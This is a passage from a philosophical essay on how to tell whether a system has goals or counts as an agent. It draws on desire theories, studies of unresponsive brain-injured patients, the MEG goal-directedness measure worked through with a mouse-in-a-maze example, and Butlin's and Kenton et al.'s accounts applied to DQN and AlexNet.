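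It is hard to say what makes the remaining attitude a want. A creature that only sorted weather into snow and everything else would also note whether it was snowing. Roughley lists other typical effects of wanting, such as noticing relevant information and fantasising, which could distinguish a creature that wants from one that only sorts. But he thinks a creature could lack these effects too and still want things. Without them, nothing he describes separates a standard from a mere category. He allows that we might not call what is left "wanting" in the everyday sense.

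Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) ties desire to learning. He starts from the brain's reward system, which releases the chemical dopamine and contributes to action, pleasure and some aspects of thought. Carolyn Morillo had argued that this system's activity is pleasure itself. Schroeder regards pleasure as one of its effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence for his view: rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through it. He thinks the system's activity is a kind of unconscious learning, and that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning.

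On Schroeder's theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, provided that it could represent things and learn in the right way. It could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being moved to do anything about either. Critics find this hard to accept because action and feeling are central to our ordinary idea of desire. The theory also implies, surprisingly, that one of Strawson's weather watchers that was miserable whenever it rained would have no desires if its mind didn't learn in this way. AI developers also use the word "reward" for a training signal, but the shared word doesn't show that a system they train has desires in Schroeder's sense.

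### Patients who cannot respond

People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes or blinking. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), this way. An assistant read out the alphabet, and he blinked his left eye when she reached the right letter. Each blink carried little information, but together they made clear what he wanted to say.

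The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who was in a vegetative state five months after a severe brain injury, awake but showing no outward sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced a distinct pattern of brain activity, similar to that of healthy volunteers.

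Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 353 adults with brain injuries for brain responses to instructions, at six centres in several countries. Staff examined each patient at the bedside without knowing the results of the brain tests. Within seven days of the examination, each patient had an fMRI scan, an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) or both, while being given instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand".

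Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on at least one brain test. These were 28 of the 140 in a coma or vegetative state and 32 of the 101 who showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

The brain tests also missed 69 of the 112 patients (62%) who visibly responded to commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside. Bodien and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the tasks require minutes of sustained attention and partly because the analysis is designed to avoid false positives. Suppose that the tests miss hidden responders at the same rate and never give a false positive. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being able to follow commands, a negative result should lower that only to (0.5 × 0.62) / (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5), or about 38%.

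The 25% figure may not hold for patients in general. The centres recruited and tested patients in different ways, and the share of hidden responders they found ranged from 2% to 45%. Patients with long-standing injuries had all survived and reached a specialist centre. The number of tests a patient had probably mattered too. Of the 79 unresponsive patients who had both tests, 36 responded on at least one, compared with 24 of the 162 who had only one.

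Even so, the study makes it very likely that some people pursue the simple goal of doing what someone has asked without any visible sign of it. According to *Can she hear me?*, an article about such patients, movement was traditionally the only reliable sign that they could follow instructions. A scan that reveals this ability in a patient who already had it adds to the evidence that she has a goal, without affecting whether she has one.

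But not all brain activity is evidence of a goal. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands from patients whose brains process speech but show no sign of doing so consciously. The response to the tennis request suggests that the patient is carrying out an instruction and not just hearing it.

These patients differ from Strawson's weather watchers. They can imagine playing tennis on request, which is a mental act the weather watchers can't perform, and they may be disposed to do much more if they recover movement. So the study supports the claim that a being can have a goal without visible behaviour, but not Strawson's stronger claim that a being can want things without any disposition to act.

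The patients also have a history that an AI system may lack. Before their injuries they moved, spoke, and got much of what they wanted by acting, and their families can often say what they liked and disliked. According to the functional version of the action-based theory, this history matters because the patients' desires may still have the function of producing actions that they can no longer perform. Doctors can also compare the patients' scans with those of healthy volunteers, who have the same kind of brain and can confirm that they were imagining tennis.

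The bank's loan program has only ever printed "yes" or "no", and we have no reason to think it ever enjoyed seeing a loan repaid. An AI system that acted in the world during training and then lost its output channels would be more like the patients, because it would at least have acted in the past. Even then, a researcher who found a pattern of activity inside it would have no healthy volunteers for comparison, and would need another way to show that the pattern was part of pursuing a goal.

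## A mouse in a maze with no cheese

When researchers can't find a goal inside a system, they have to rely on what the system does. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a formula for how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it has a particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) derives it from Dennett's intentional stance, so it is a numerical version of the prediction test. We can use it to calculate how much evidence remains when a system has few outputs, weak effects or little information.

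### How the score works

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small maze. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes either left or right.

The observer starts with a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. The position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese. The observer then identifies the mouse's movement as the possible decision and proposes a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

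The next step is to work out how a mouse with that goal would behave. A mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues use a family of policies that covers every level of competence, from always getting the cheese to never getting it. For each average utility a mouse could achieve, the family contains the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy measures randomness, hence the name. One mouse might always get the cheese when the cheese is on the left and get it 60% of the time when it is on the right, which is 80% overall. The family leaves this policy out and includes the one that succeeds 80% of the time on each side, because a preference for the left isn't part of wanting cheese.

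For a single decision, the policies in the family have the form

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[U | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d′* exp(β · E[U | *d′*, *s*])

Here *s* is what the mouse senses, *d* is the way it goes, and E[U | *d*, *s*] is the average utility of going that way in that situation. The number β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, at β = log 2 it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and as β grows without limit it always does. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

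The score is the amount by which the best policy in the family predicts the system better than chance does:

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

In this formula π is the system's actual policy, π′ ranges over the family for the utility function U, and *n* is the number of options. E_π is an average over what the system does, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

If a mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the policy that predicts it best gives probability 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting by chance gives log 0.5, about −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and it scores 0.69.

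These numbers measure the evidence that the mouse is seeking cheese. Each move by the perfect mouse is twice as likely if it is seeking cheese as if it is choosing at random, so after 20 trials the evidence favours cheese-seeking by about a million to one. If the 80% mouse heads for the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, that record is only about 47 times as likely for a mouse that does so 80% of the time as for one that chooses at random.

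### Few outputs, weak effects and missing information

The calculations in this part apply the formula from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* to the loan program's three kinds of limit, but they do not appear in that paper.

A system with *n* options can score at most log *n* on one decision, because no prediction can be better than certain. The limit is log 2, or 0.69, with two options and 1.39 with four. A single "yes" from the loan program is therefore never strong evidence of any goal. But scores add up over many decisions, so having few options slows the accumulation of evidence without limiting the total. Twenty perfect choices between two options can score as much as ten perfect choices among four.

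Weakening the mouse's effect on the outcome doesn't change its score unless the effect disappears entirely. Suppose the floor is icy and the mouse slides the wrong way with probability *r*. Choosing the cheese's side now has an average utility of 1 − 2*r*, and choosing the other side has −(1 − 2*r*), so the ice has multiplied every utility by 1 − 2*r*. MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero leaves the score unchanged, because a different β makes up for it. The 80% mouse therefore still scores 0.19 whether it slips 25% or 49% of the time. At exactly one half, both choices have the same average utility, so the only policy left in the family is the random one and the score drops to zero.

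The earlier point that an observer learns less from a mouse's choices when less depends on them assumed that the observer had already decided how careful the mouse is, so it doesn't contradict this result. If we hold β at log 2, we expect the mouse to choose the cheese's side 80% of the time on a dry floor, 67% of the time when it slips on a quarter of its moves, and 50% of the time when it slips on half of them. MacDermott and colleagues let β vary because otherwise the score would depend on the units of utility. With β fixed at 1, for example, doubling the utilities would make the perfect mouse look more goal-directed.

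Voting provides a good argument for their choice. One person's vote almost never decides an election, yet it is usually excellent evidence of whom that person wants to win. An observer who expected people to act carelessly whenever their actions had little effect would wrongly predict that voters mark their ballots nearly at random. But β may have to be very large. When the mouse slips 49% of the time, the best prediction of the 80% mouse requires a β of about 35, compared with 0.69 on a dry floor. The formula does not penalize the assumption that a mouse is so sensitive to tiny differences.

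Now suppose the mouse can't sense the cheese. If the cheese lies left or right equally often, nothing the mouse does changes its average success, so it scores zero. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, a mouse that always goes right scores the full 0.69, even if it has no information about where the cheese is on a given day or whether it got the cheese the day before. So a goal can show in a system's behaviour even when the system gets no feedback.

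But a clockwork mouse that can only turn right would also get 0.69. Without any information about the cheese, the only two policies that involve no chance are "always right" and "always left", and both get the full score, for a reason explained below. A mouse that can sense the cheese has four such policies, because it could also go towards the cheese or away from it. If the cheese is on each side equally often, always turning the same way scores zero. For a loan program with twenty different applications and one right answer to each, only two of about a million policies get the full score. Information about the world gives a system more ways to behave that don't fit the goal, so a good fit is better evidence that the system has that goal.

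### Goals that a system cannot affect

The icy floor with even odds is an example of a general result. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions have no causal influence on anything its utility depends on, its score is zero. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, so the family contains only the random policy, which can't predict better than itself.

MacDermott and colleagues claim that a system can never be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect. This agrees with the verdict that the thermostat with a cut wire has no goal of its own concerning the room. In the case of Strawson's weather watchers, the claim seems to assume what he denies. MacDermott and colleagues say that they take pursuing a goal to be a matter of affecting the world, and that not all philosophers agree. In discussing their method's limits, they also warn that a lack of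 evidence for a goal need not mean there isn't one, which is easier to defend than their claim. The brain-injured patients who imagined playing tennis would have scored zero on everything staff could see at the bedside, yet they were following instructions.

Rajcic and Søgaard test the formula on three odd cases. In the first, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. They acknowledge that the mouse scores zero, but object that zero is also the highest score available in this maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

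Equal scores of zero don't make the measure permissive, though. A score of zero means that predictions of the mouse's behavior that mention cheese are no better than chance, which is a reason not to attribute the goal. The objection would work against a measure that divided a system's score by the highest score available, because in this maze that would mean dividing zero by zero, and the result would be undefined.

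A search for something that isn't there is a harder problem. A mouse that checks every corner once and then starts again is surely better evidence of a search for cheese than a mouse that sits and washes, yet both score zero. The outcome changes if the observer considers more than one maze. Suppose an experimenter puts cheese in one maze out of a thousand, on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse can't tell which maze has it. Going right then improves its chances of finding cheese very slightly, and since small effects count as much as large ones, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69. So the zero depends on treating the empty maze as the only one the mouse could have been in. An observer who knows that mice usually live where there is food has a reason to consider other mazes too.

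The second case replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the result about causal influence may already cover this case, and it does. If we count staying put as the stone's only option, its highest possible score is log 1, which is zero. If we imagine that it "chooses" left or right but never moves, its choices have no influence and it again scores zero. It would score highly only if an observer listed moves it can't make and then gave it the goal of staying where it is, which is how Dennett's lectern gets its invented desire.

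The third case is the black hole collector, a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. It scores zero for the goal of reaching the black hole because every policy has the same average utility, which is all the proof requires. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the verdict depends on how we set up the model, because we could represent the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. That would leave the score at zero. The setup does affect whether the observer considers other goals. A mouse that always took the left-hand route would score 0.69 for the goal of going in by the left, which is compatible with the zero because the two scores are for different goals.

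The black hole is an extreme case of a goal that is too easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues studied milder cases in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They computed the best policy for reaching a goal region, then enlarged the region from one square to four. The score for reaching the region, which adds up many decisions, fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so its behaviour was good evidence of a narrower goal than the one it had been given.

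### A mouse that always misses

Policies with negative values of β describe mice that tend to avoid the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it, so it also scores 0.69, as MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote. The score is meant to show how unlikely a system's results are to be accidental, and never getting the cheese is no more likely by accident than always getting it. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative for every policy that does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that can be negative, though it compares an agent's performance with its own abilities.

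This helps to separate failure from aversion. A mouse that wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell will make mistakes in both directions, and the worse its sense of smell, the closer its score will be to zero. A mouse that misses the cheese far more often than it would by chance must have some information about where the cheese is. Its score is high but has a minus sign, so the mouse seems averse to cheese.

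But a mouse that wants the cheese could produce the same result if someone had reversed its steering, so that it turned left whenever it tried to turn right. It would miss the cheese every time because it was trying to get it. With the minus sign it would score −0.69, the same as a mouse that hates cheese. No number of trials would tell the two mice apart unless they could find out how their trials ended and adjust. Then the one with reversed steering would change its choices and the one that hates cheese wouldn't.

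An observer could also try to find out what the mouse thinks its situation is. Arghal and colleagues did this with their language model by training a small classifier to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches are probably luck, since there are only four possible moves and an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good. The result still suggests that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map of the maze rather than the lack of a goal to reach the exit.

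Ordinary mistakes also lower the score sharply. In the grid with the cliff, MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that usually made the best move but sometimes moved at random. When a tenth of the moves were random, the score for the real goal was 2.4, compared with 37.8 for a flawless policy. A likely reason is that the family describes agents whose mistakes become rarer as they become more harmful, whereas these policies were as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. Slips that happen after the decision, like those on the ice, don't lower the score. An observer who can't tell whether a slip comes from the system or its surroundings could therefore give very different scores to the same behaviour.

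### Agents and devices

The clockwork mouse got a perfect score because MEG compares a goal only with chance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with explanations that don't mention goals. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, by what it is trying to achieve. If both kinds of description start out equally plausible, then

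P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, allowing for mistakes, and M_device is the same average over rules.

Three of the paper's examples come from Dennett. Physics predicts the curve a falling stone follows, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is on a "knife edge" because describing it as a device ("start heating when the temperature is below the setting") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature near the setting"). A game-playing computer can be much easier to describe as an agent. The network that picks moves for AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead, and describing it as a device would mostly take a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

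They tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device was a table that gave a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion tables. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as likely as the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as likely. The agent description was nearly 100,000 times as likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. So an agent can be recognizable even if it is inefficient, provided that its target is hard enough to reach by following a simple rule. Neither description easily explained a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave a 92% probability that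 it was a device.

Kenton and colleagues had Orseau's method in mind when they objected that a system with very few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. We can see where this objection applies by using Orseau's formulas on the mouse, with cheese as the only candidate goal (these calculations are also not in the paper). For the mouse that can't sense the cheese and always goes right, the probability that it is an agent starts at 50% and stays there however many trials it completes, because "turns right" and "wants the cheese, which is usually on the right" fit its behaviour equally well. This result is more sensible than a perfect score.

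If a mouse can sense the cheese and finds it in twenty trials, ten on each side, the probability that it is an agent rises to 85%, because a device needs separate rules for left and right while one goal covers both. If the system instead faces twenty different situations once each and does what the goal requires every time, the odds in favour of an agent are about 50,000 to 1, even though it still has only two possible outputs. The objection therefore applies to systems that face few situations, not to all systems with few outputs.

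The loan program meets many situations, but those odds overstate the case that it has a goal, because they treat a device as a table of unrelated entries, one for each application. A real program might follow a rule such as "approve anyone who earns more than a certain amount", which is as short as any goal. Orseau's formulas also allow for an agent that makes a mistake every time, so at least when there are only two options, they don't distinguish the mouse that always flees from the one that always finds the cheese.

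Kenton and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. That test can distinguish the clockwork mouse from a real one after a single change in where the cheese usually is, as long as the real mouse has time to learn about the change. MacDermott and colleagues object that the test gives only a yes or a no, and that the answer can change when an observer draws the same causal model differently. But they admit that their own score describes a system only in the conditions where it was measured, and they suggest recalculating it after changing the environment, which would combine the two ideas.

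### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard's odd cases lead up to their claim that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. One of their reasons, which they also raised with the tennis match, is that a more specific goal can fit the same behaviour. The mouse might want any cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese together with olives.

An observer can answer some of these questions by experiment, for example by putting cheddar on one side of the maze and mozzarella on the other. There will always be more goals that the experiments haven't told apart, but scientists have the same problem whenever they test a theory with limited data. The problem is more serious for the loan program, because two of its candidate goals may lead to the same answer on every possible application.

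Another reason is that agents affect one another. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, so the causal diagram contains a loop that the formula can't handle. Methods from game theory can deal with such loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Goal-directedness can therefore be hard to calculate, but this doesn't show that there is no fact to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

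On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it makes for good predictions, so several attributions can be equally good. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) similarly argues that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making some arbitrary choices, such as where the system ends and its environment begins. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this kind of view because it would make agency belong to a perspective and not to the system. It instead sorts systems into three classes by how they process information from outside, and argues that agency is possible only in the highest class.

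Defenders of measurement don't have to go that far. The speed of a train depends on what we measure it against, but people who agree on that get the same answer. Similarly, two observers who agree on a goal, a list of options and a model of the maze will calculate the same MEG for the same mouse, and the mouse's behaviour can prove them wrong about the goal. The comparison isn't perfect, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed between frames of reference, while MEG has only a partial rule of this kind. If a system's decisions can affect one thing only through a second, its MEG for the second is at least as high as for the first. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow.

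Orseau and colleagues agree that their probability is subjective but point out that an observer's initial bias fades as the record of behaviour gets longer. It fades slowly for a system that produces few outputs in few kinds of situation. One assumption reversed the result when the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description fitted much better than the device description if it allowed for a change of goal, and much worse if it didn't.

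So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means little unless we know what goal and what model it assumes. On that condition, they are willing to accept such scores as useful tools. But they haven't shown that one attribution is as good as any other. The observer's choices matter more when a system has little effect on the world. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. They avoid this by scoring goals about something other than the outputs, such as the cheese or the mouse's position. For the loan program, that would be repayment, which its answers affect only if the clerk acts on them.

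## An image classifier and a game-playing program

A clockwork mouse that always turns right and a mouse that wants the cheese on the right can behave identically. To tell them apart, an observer could ask how each came to turn right, or what each would do if turning right led somewhere else. The philosopher Patrick Butlin bases his account of goals on a system's history, while Kenton and colleagues base theirs on what the system would do if its actions had different effects. The two accounts disagree about trained programs that no longer learn. The bank's loan program would be an example if its developers had trained it by reinforcement.

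### What a classifier learns

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. On this theory, an output is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

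Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view, and because of this correlation the state comes to trigger pecking. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets and that eating them is an action.

The learning requirement excludes the thermostat, because its designers connected low temperatures to the switch. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin replies that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, but admits that a full defence would take more.

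His own objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigned a probability to each category for every picture, and a procedure compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the weights to make the right answer more likely. In the trained network, some pattern of activity correlates with pandas and causes the answer "panda". Training kept the link between the pattern and the answer because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has the function of classifying pictures, but having a function isn't enough to make something an agent, since a heart has the function of pumping blood and isn't one.

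### How credit reaches earlier moves

AlexNet's developers trained it with supervised learning, in which the feedback on each example is the correct output. The system's outputs don't affect which inputs come next, so if AlexNet calls a panda a bus, the next picture is the same as it would have been otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the reward doesn't specify what the best output would have been, and the next input depends partly on the last output.

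Butlin illustrates this with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and its outputs were the moves a human player could make with a joystick. A move can be essential to winning without changing the score, so the program needs some way to give it credit. DQN does this by estimating Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. It chooses the action with the highest estimate, and after each move it adjusts that estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

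R + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward for the move just made, *s′* is the new situation, and *a′* is the action with the highest estimate in *s′*. The discount factor *γ* sets the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose a game begins in a room with a coin and a key. Taking the coin scores 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key scores nothing but leads to a second room, where the only move is to open a chest, which scores 10 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let each update halve the error.

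The first time the program takes the key and opens the chest, its estimate for the chest rises to 5, but its estimate for the key stays at 0 because the chest's estimate was still 0 when the program took the key. The second time, taking the key produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the key's estimate rises to 2.25. The coin's estimate can't rise above 1, so from then on the program chooses the key. With more practice, the estimates approach 10 for the chest and 9 for the key.

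Butlin calls this behaviour instrumental because the program takes the key for what it makes possible later. On his view, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and if it works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as one game. AlexNet fails this condition because, even if its answers affected the next picture, its training would still compare each answer only with the label for the current one.

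Butlin connects this to the theory that a biological trait's function is to do whatever caused natural selection to preserve it. Training preserves some combinations of weights because of what they do, so it can give functions to parts of both AlexNet and DQN. But only DQN's training lets us explain a move by its contribution to later reward. That explanation is about the whole program's behaviour over a game, so Butlin says the whole program has a goal. He doesn't mean that it has the goal in mind, as a person might.

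### Borderline learners

Butlin counts two less familiar systems, R-Max and Monte Carlo control, as agents. R-Max learns one table of what each action leads to and another of the rewards, and uses them to calculate the best sequence of actions a fixed number of steps ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many complete games, averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and then favours actions with high averages. It never represents where an action leads, but the consequences of its actions still affect the averages. Butlin excludes a program that plans with a model its programmer supplied, because it doesn't learn.

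Butlin is less convincing on "bandit" problems, in which a system faces something like a row of slot machines and has to find out which pays best, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. He concludes that systems for solving these problems generally aren't agents, since they have no later opportunities to prepare for. But a system that tried every machine, settled on the best one and switched when another began to pay more would be learning from the effects of its own outputs. It seems reasonable to say that it pursues payouts, even though it can't do anything as sophisticated as fetch a key.

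Another difficult case is a program that copies DQN. Developers could record DQN's moves and use supervised learning to train a second program to make the same move in every situation. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training compared each move with a recorded one and did not depend on what the moves led to. The chest helps to explain why the copy takes the key, but only because it explains why the recordings contain that move. He also accepts that "swampman", an exact replica of a human adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent, because it would have no history of learning.

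If DQN and a perfect copy are both frozen, they will do the same thing in every situation, so Butlin's distinction doesn't help predict what either will do. It becomes useful if training resumes. If the key then stopped opening the door, DQN's training would eventually lead it to take the coin, while the copy's training would keep teaching it to match the old recordings.

### Changing what actions do

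Kenton and colleagues say that a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, sets a price because it expects a profit, and would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. But a rock that happens to fit a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticize the method of Orseau and colleagues, which uses only a system's actual behavior and could therefore classify an accidental fit as the pursuit of a goal.

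The mouse on the icy floor, which slips a quarter of the time, gets the cheese 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times out of ten, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and going left with probability 0.70. The values also swap if the cheese is still usually on the right but the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, because aiming left is then the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that wants cheese should change direction in either case once it has learned about the change, but a clockwork mouse won't.

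If the mouse slips on the ice exactly half the time, both directions are equally good. Moving the cheese then gives it no reason to change direction, so its MEG for cheese-seeking is zero. Kenton and colleagues' test also covers what the mouse would do on other floors, so it can still identify a cheese-seeker that would head for the cheese if the ice melted. A system can therefore count as having a goal even when it currently cannot affect whether that goal is achieved.

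The same method can show whether a system wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. If the experimenter starts giving out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that went right only to get cheese no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice. A mouse that likes the right-hand square will keep adjusting its aim. But Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out the thing an agent values, their procedure may label a means to it as the goal. For example, an observer who left out the cheese would conclude that the mouse wanted to be on the right.

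### Frozen policies and the processes that made them

A thermostat can't adapt to a heater that cools the room, though its designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. They reason the same way about reinforcement learning, where retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy but a frozen policy generally stays the same. They therefore count the policy together with its training as the agent.

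Suppose someone reverses the joystick of a frozen DQN, so that "left" moves its character right. The program will keep choosing the moves that used to score and will probably lose every game. Butlin would still call it an agent, because he counts an output as an action if the right kind of learning produced it, even if that learning is over. On his account, the program has a goal and is failing to reach it. Kenton and colleagues would attribute a goal only to the program together with its training, not to the frozen program alone.

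Butlin considers defining agents by their capacity to learn, and admits that this has some attraction. It would make DQN an agent before training, when its moves are random, and no longer an agent once frozen. On his own view, DQN becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. This explains well how a frozen program came to behave as it does, but it can mislead anyone predicting what the program will do next. Saying that DQN wants a high score wrongly suggests that it will look for a way around the reversed joystick.

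Counting the creation process as part of the system matters more for DQN than for the thermostat. The thermostat's creation process includes engineers who already wanted warm rooms, so calling the combination an agent adds little to the fact that the engineers had a goal. DQN's developers chose the score as its reward, but an automatic procedure found its moves and would have found others if the games had worked differently.

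The same reasoning seems to apply to AlexNet. If its developers had swapped the labels for pandas and buses, training would have produced a program with those answers swapped. AlexNet together with its training could therefore count as an agent with the goal of matching labels, if we treat the score each answer receives in training as one of the answer's effects. This wouldn't give it a goal about what happens when people use its answers, because nothing in its training responds to that.

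The dispute about frozen programs arises partly from how people build them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. Developers who think of learning this way have a natural reason to stop training once a program plays well enough. If DQN kept learning while in use, both accounts would count it as an agent.

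### Adapting without further training

A frozen program can still plan, so it is not necessarily a fixed set of habits. A chess program that searches ahead can find a new plan when its opponent blocks the old one. But if the rules changed so that bishops moved like rooks, and nobody updated the program's model of the game, it would go on planning with the old rules. Planning alone lets a frozen program handle new situations, but it can handle changes in what its actions do only if information about those changes reaches its model.

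Training can provide this too. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes AdA, a system whose training on a wide variety of tasks gave it a method for learning new tasks from a few examples. Such a system can use feedback during a run to discover what its actions do and change its behaviour accordingly, even if its weights stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues say only that learned policies "in general" aren't agents, so such a policy could still count as one under their definition.

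A person can have a goal without getting feedback on it. A castaway who throws messages in bottles into the sea may never find out whether anyone reads them, but she still wants to be rescued. If she learned that every bottle breaks on a reef, she would try something else, perhaps a signal fire. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed that their actions have different consequences. The castaway meets this standard because she could use the information, even if she never gets it. A frozen AlexNet doesn't, because it would give the same answers to the same pictures whatever those answers now caused.

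Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* also separates having goals from being able to affect the world. It describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Dung says people with locked-in syndrome lack efficacy but are still agents, with high values on the other four.

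### Making labels out of rewards

Butlin's contrast depends on a real difference between supervised and reinforcement learning, but the two have much in common. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild 2026), an unpublished draft on what AI suggests about human learning, argues that they differ mainly in how much work it takes to obtain the feedback signal. A chess program may learn only at the end of a long game whether it has won or lost. Temporal-difference learning makes this signal more useful by training the program to predict how promising each position is, using the final result or the program's own later estimates as targets.

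In the game with the key, the program's estimate for taking the key was 0 and its target was 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. That target works like a label, so the program can adjust its weights much as AlexNet does. Butlin himself notes that DQN's Q-function is somewhat like the correct answers in supervised learning.

The similarity doesn't undermine Butlin's argument, because the label for a picture of a panda is "panda" whatever AlexNet answers, while the target of 4.5 depended on where the key led. So what engineers call a training method matters less than whether its targets carry information about the effects of the system's own outputs. If the bank retrained its loan program on loans the program had approved, this would still be supervised learning, but the labels would record consequences of the program's earlier answers. Butlin would probably still deny that the program was an agent, because approving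 one loan doesn't affect which application comes next. In that respect the program would resemble the system choosing among slot machines.

### Habits and reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment may reasonably be said to act for reasons. In a game where taking a key leads to a chest, DQN, which has no such model, has a high estimate for taking the key but doesn't represent the chest as what the key leads to. R-Max does learn a model. It would have one table entry for where the key leads and another for the reward, and would choose the key by combining them.

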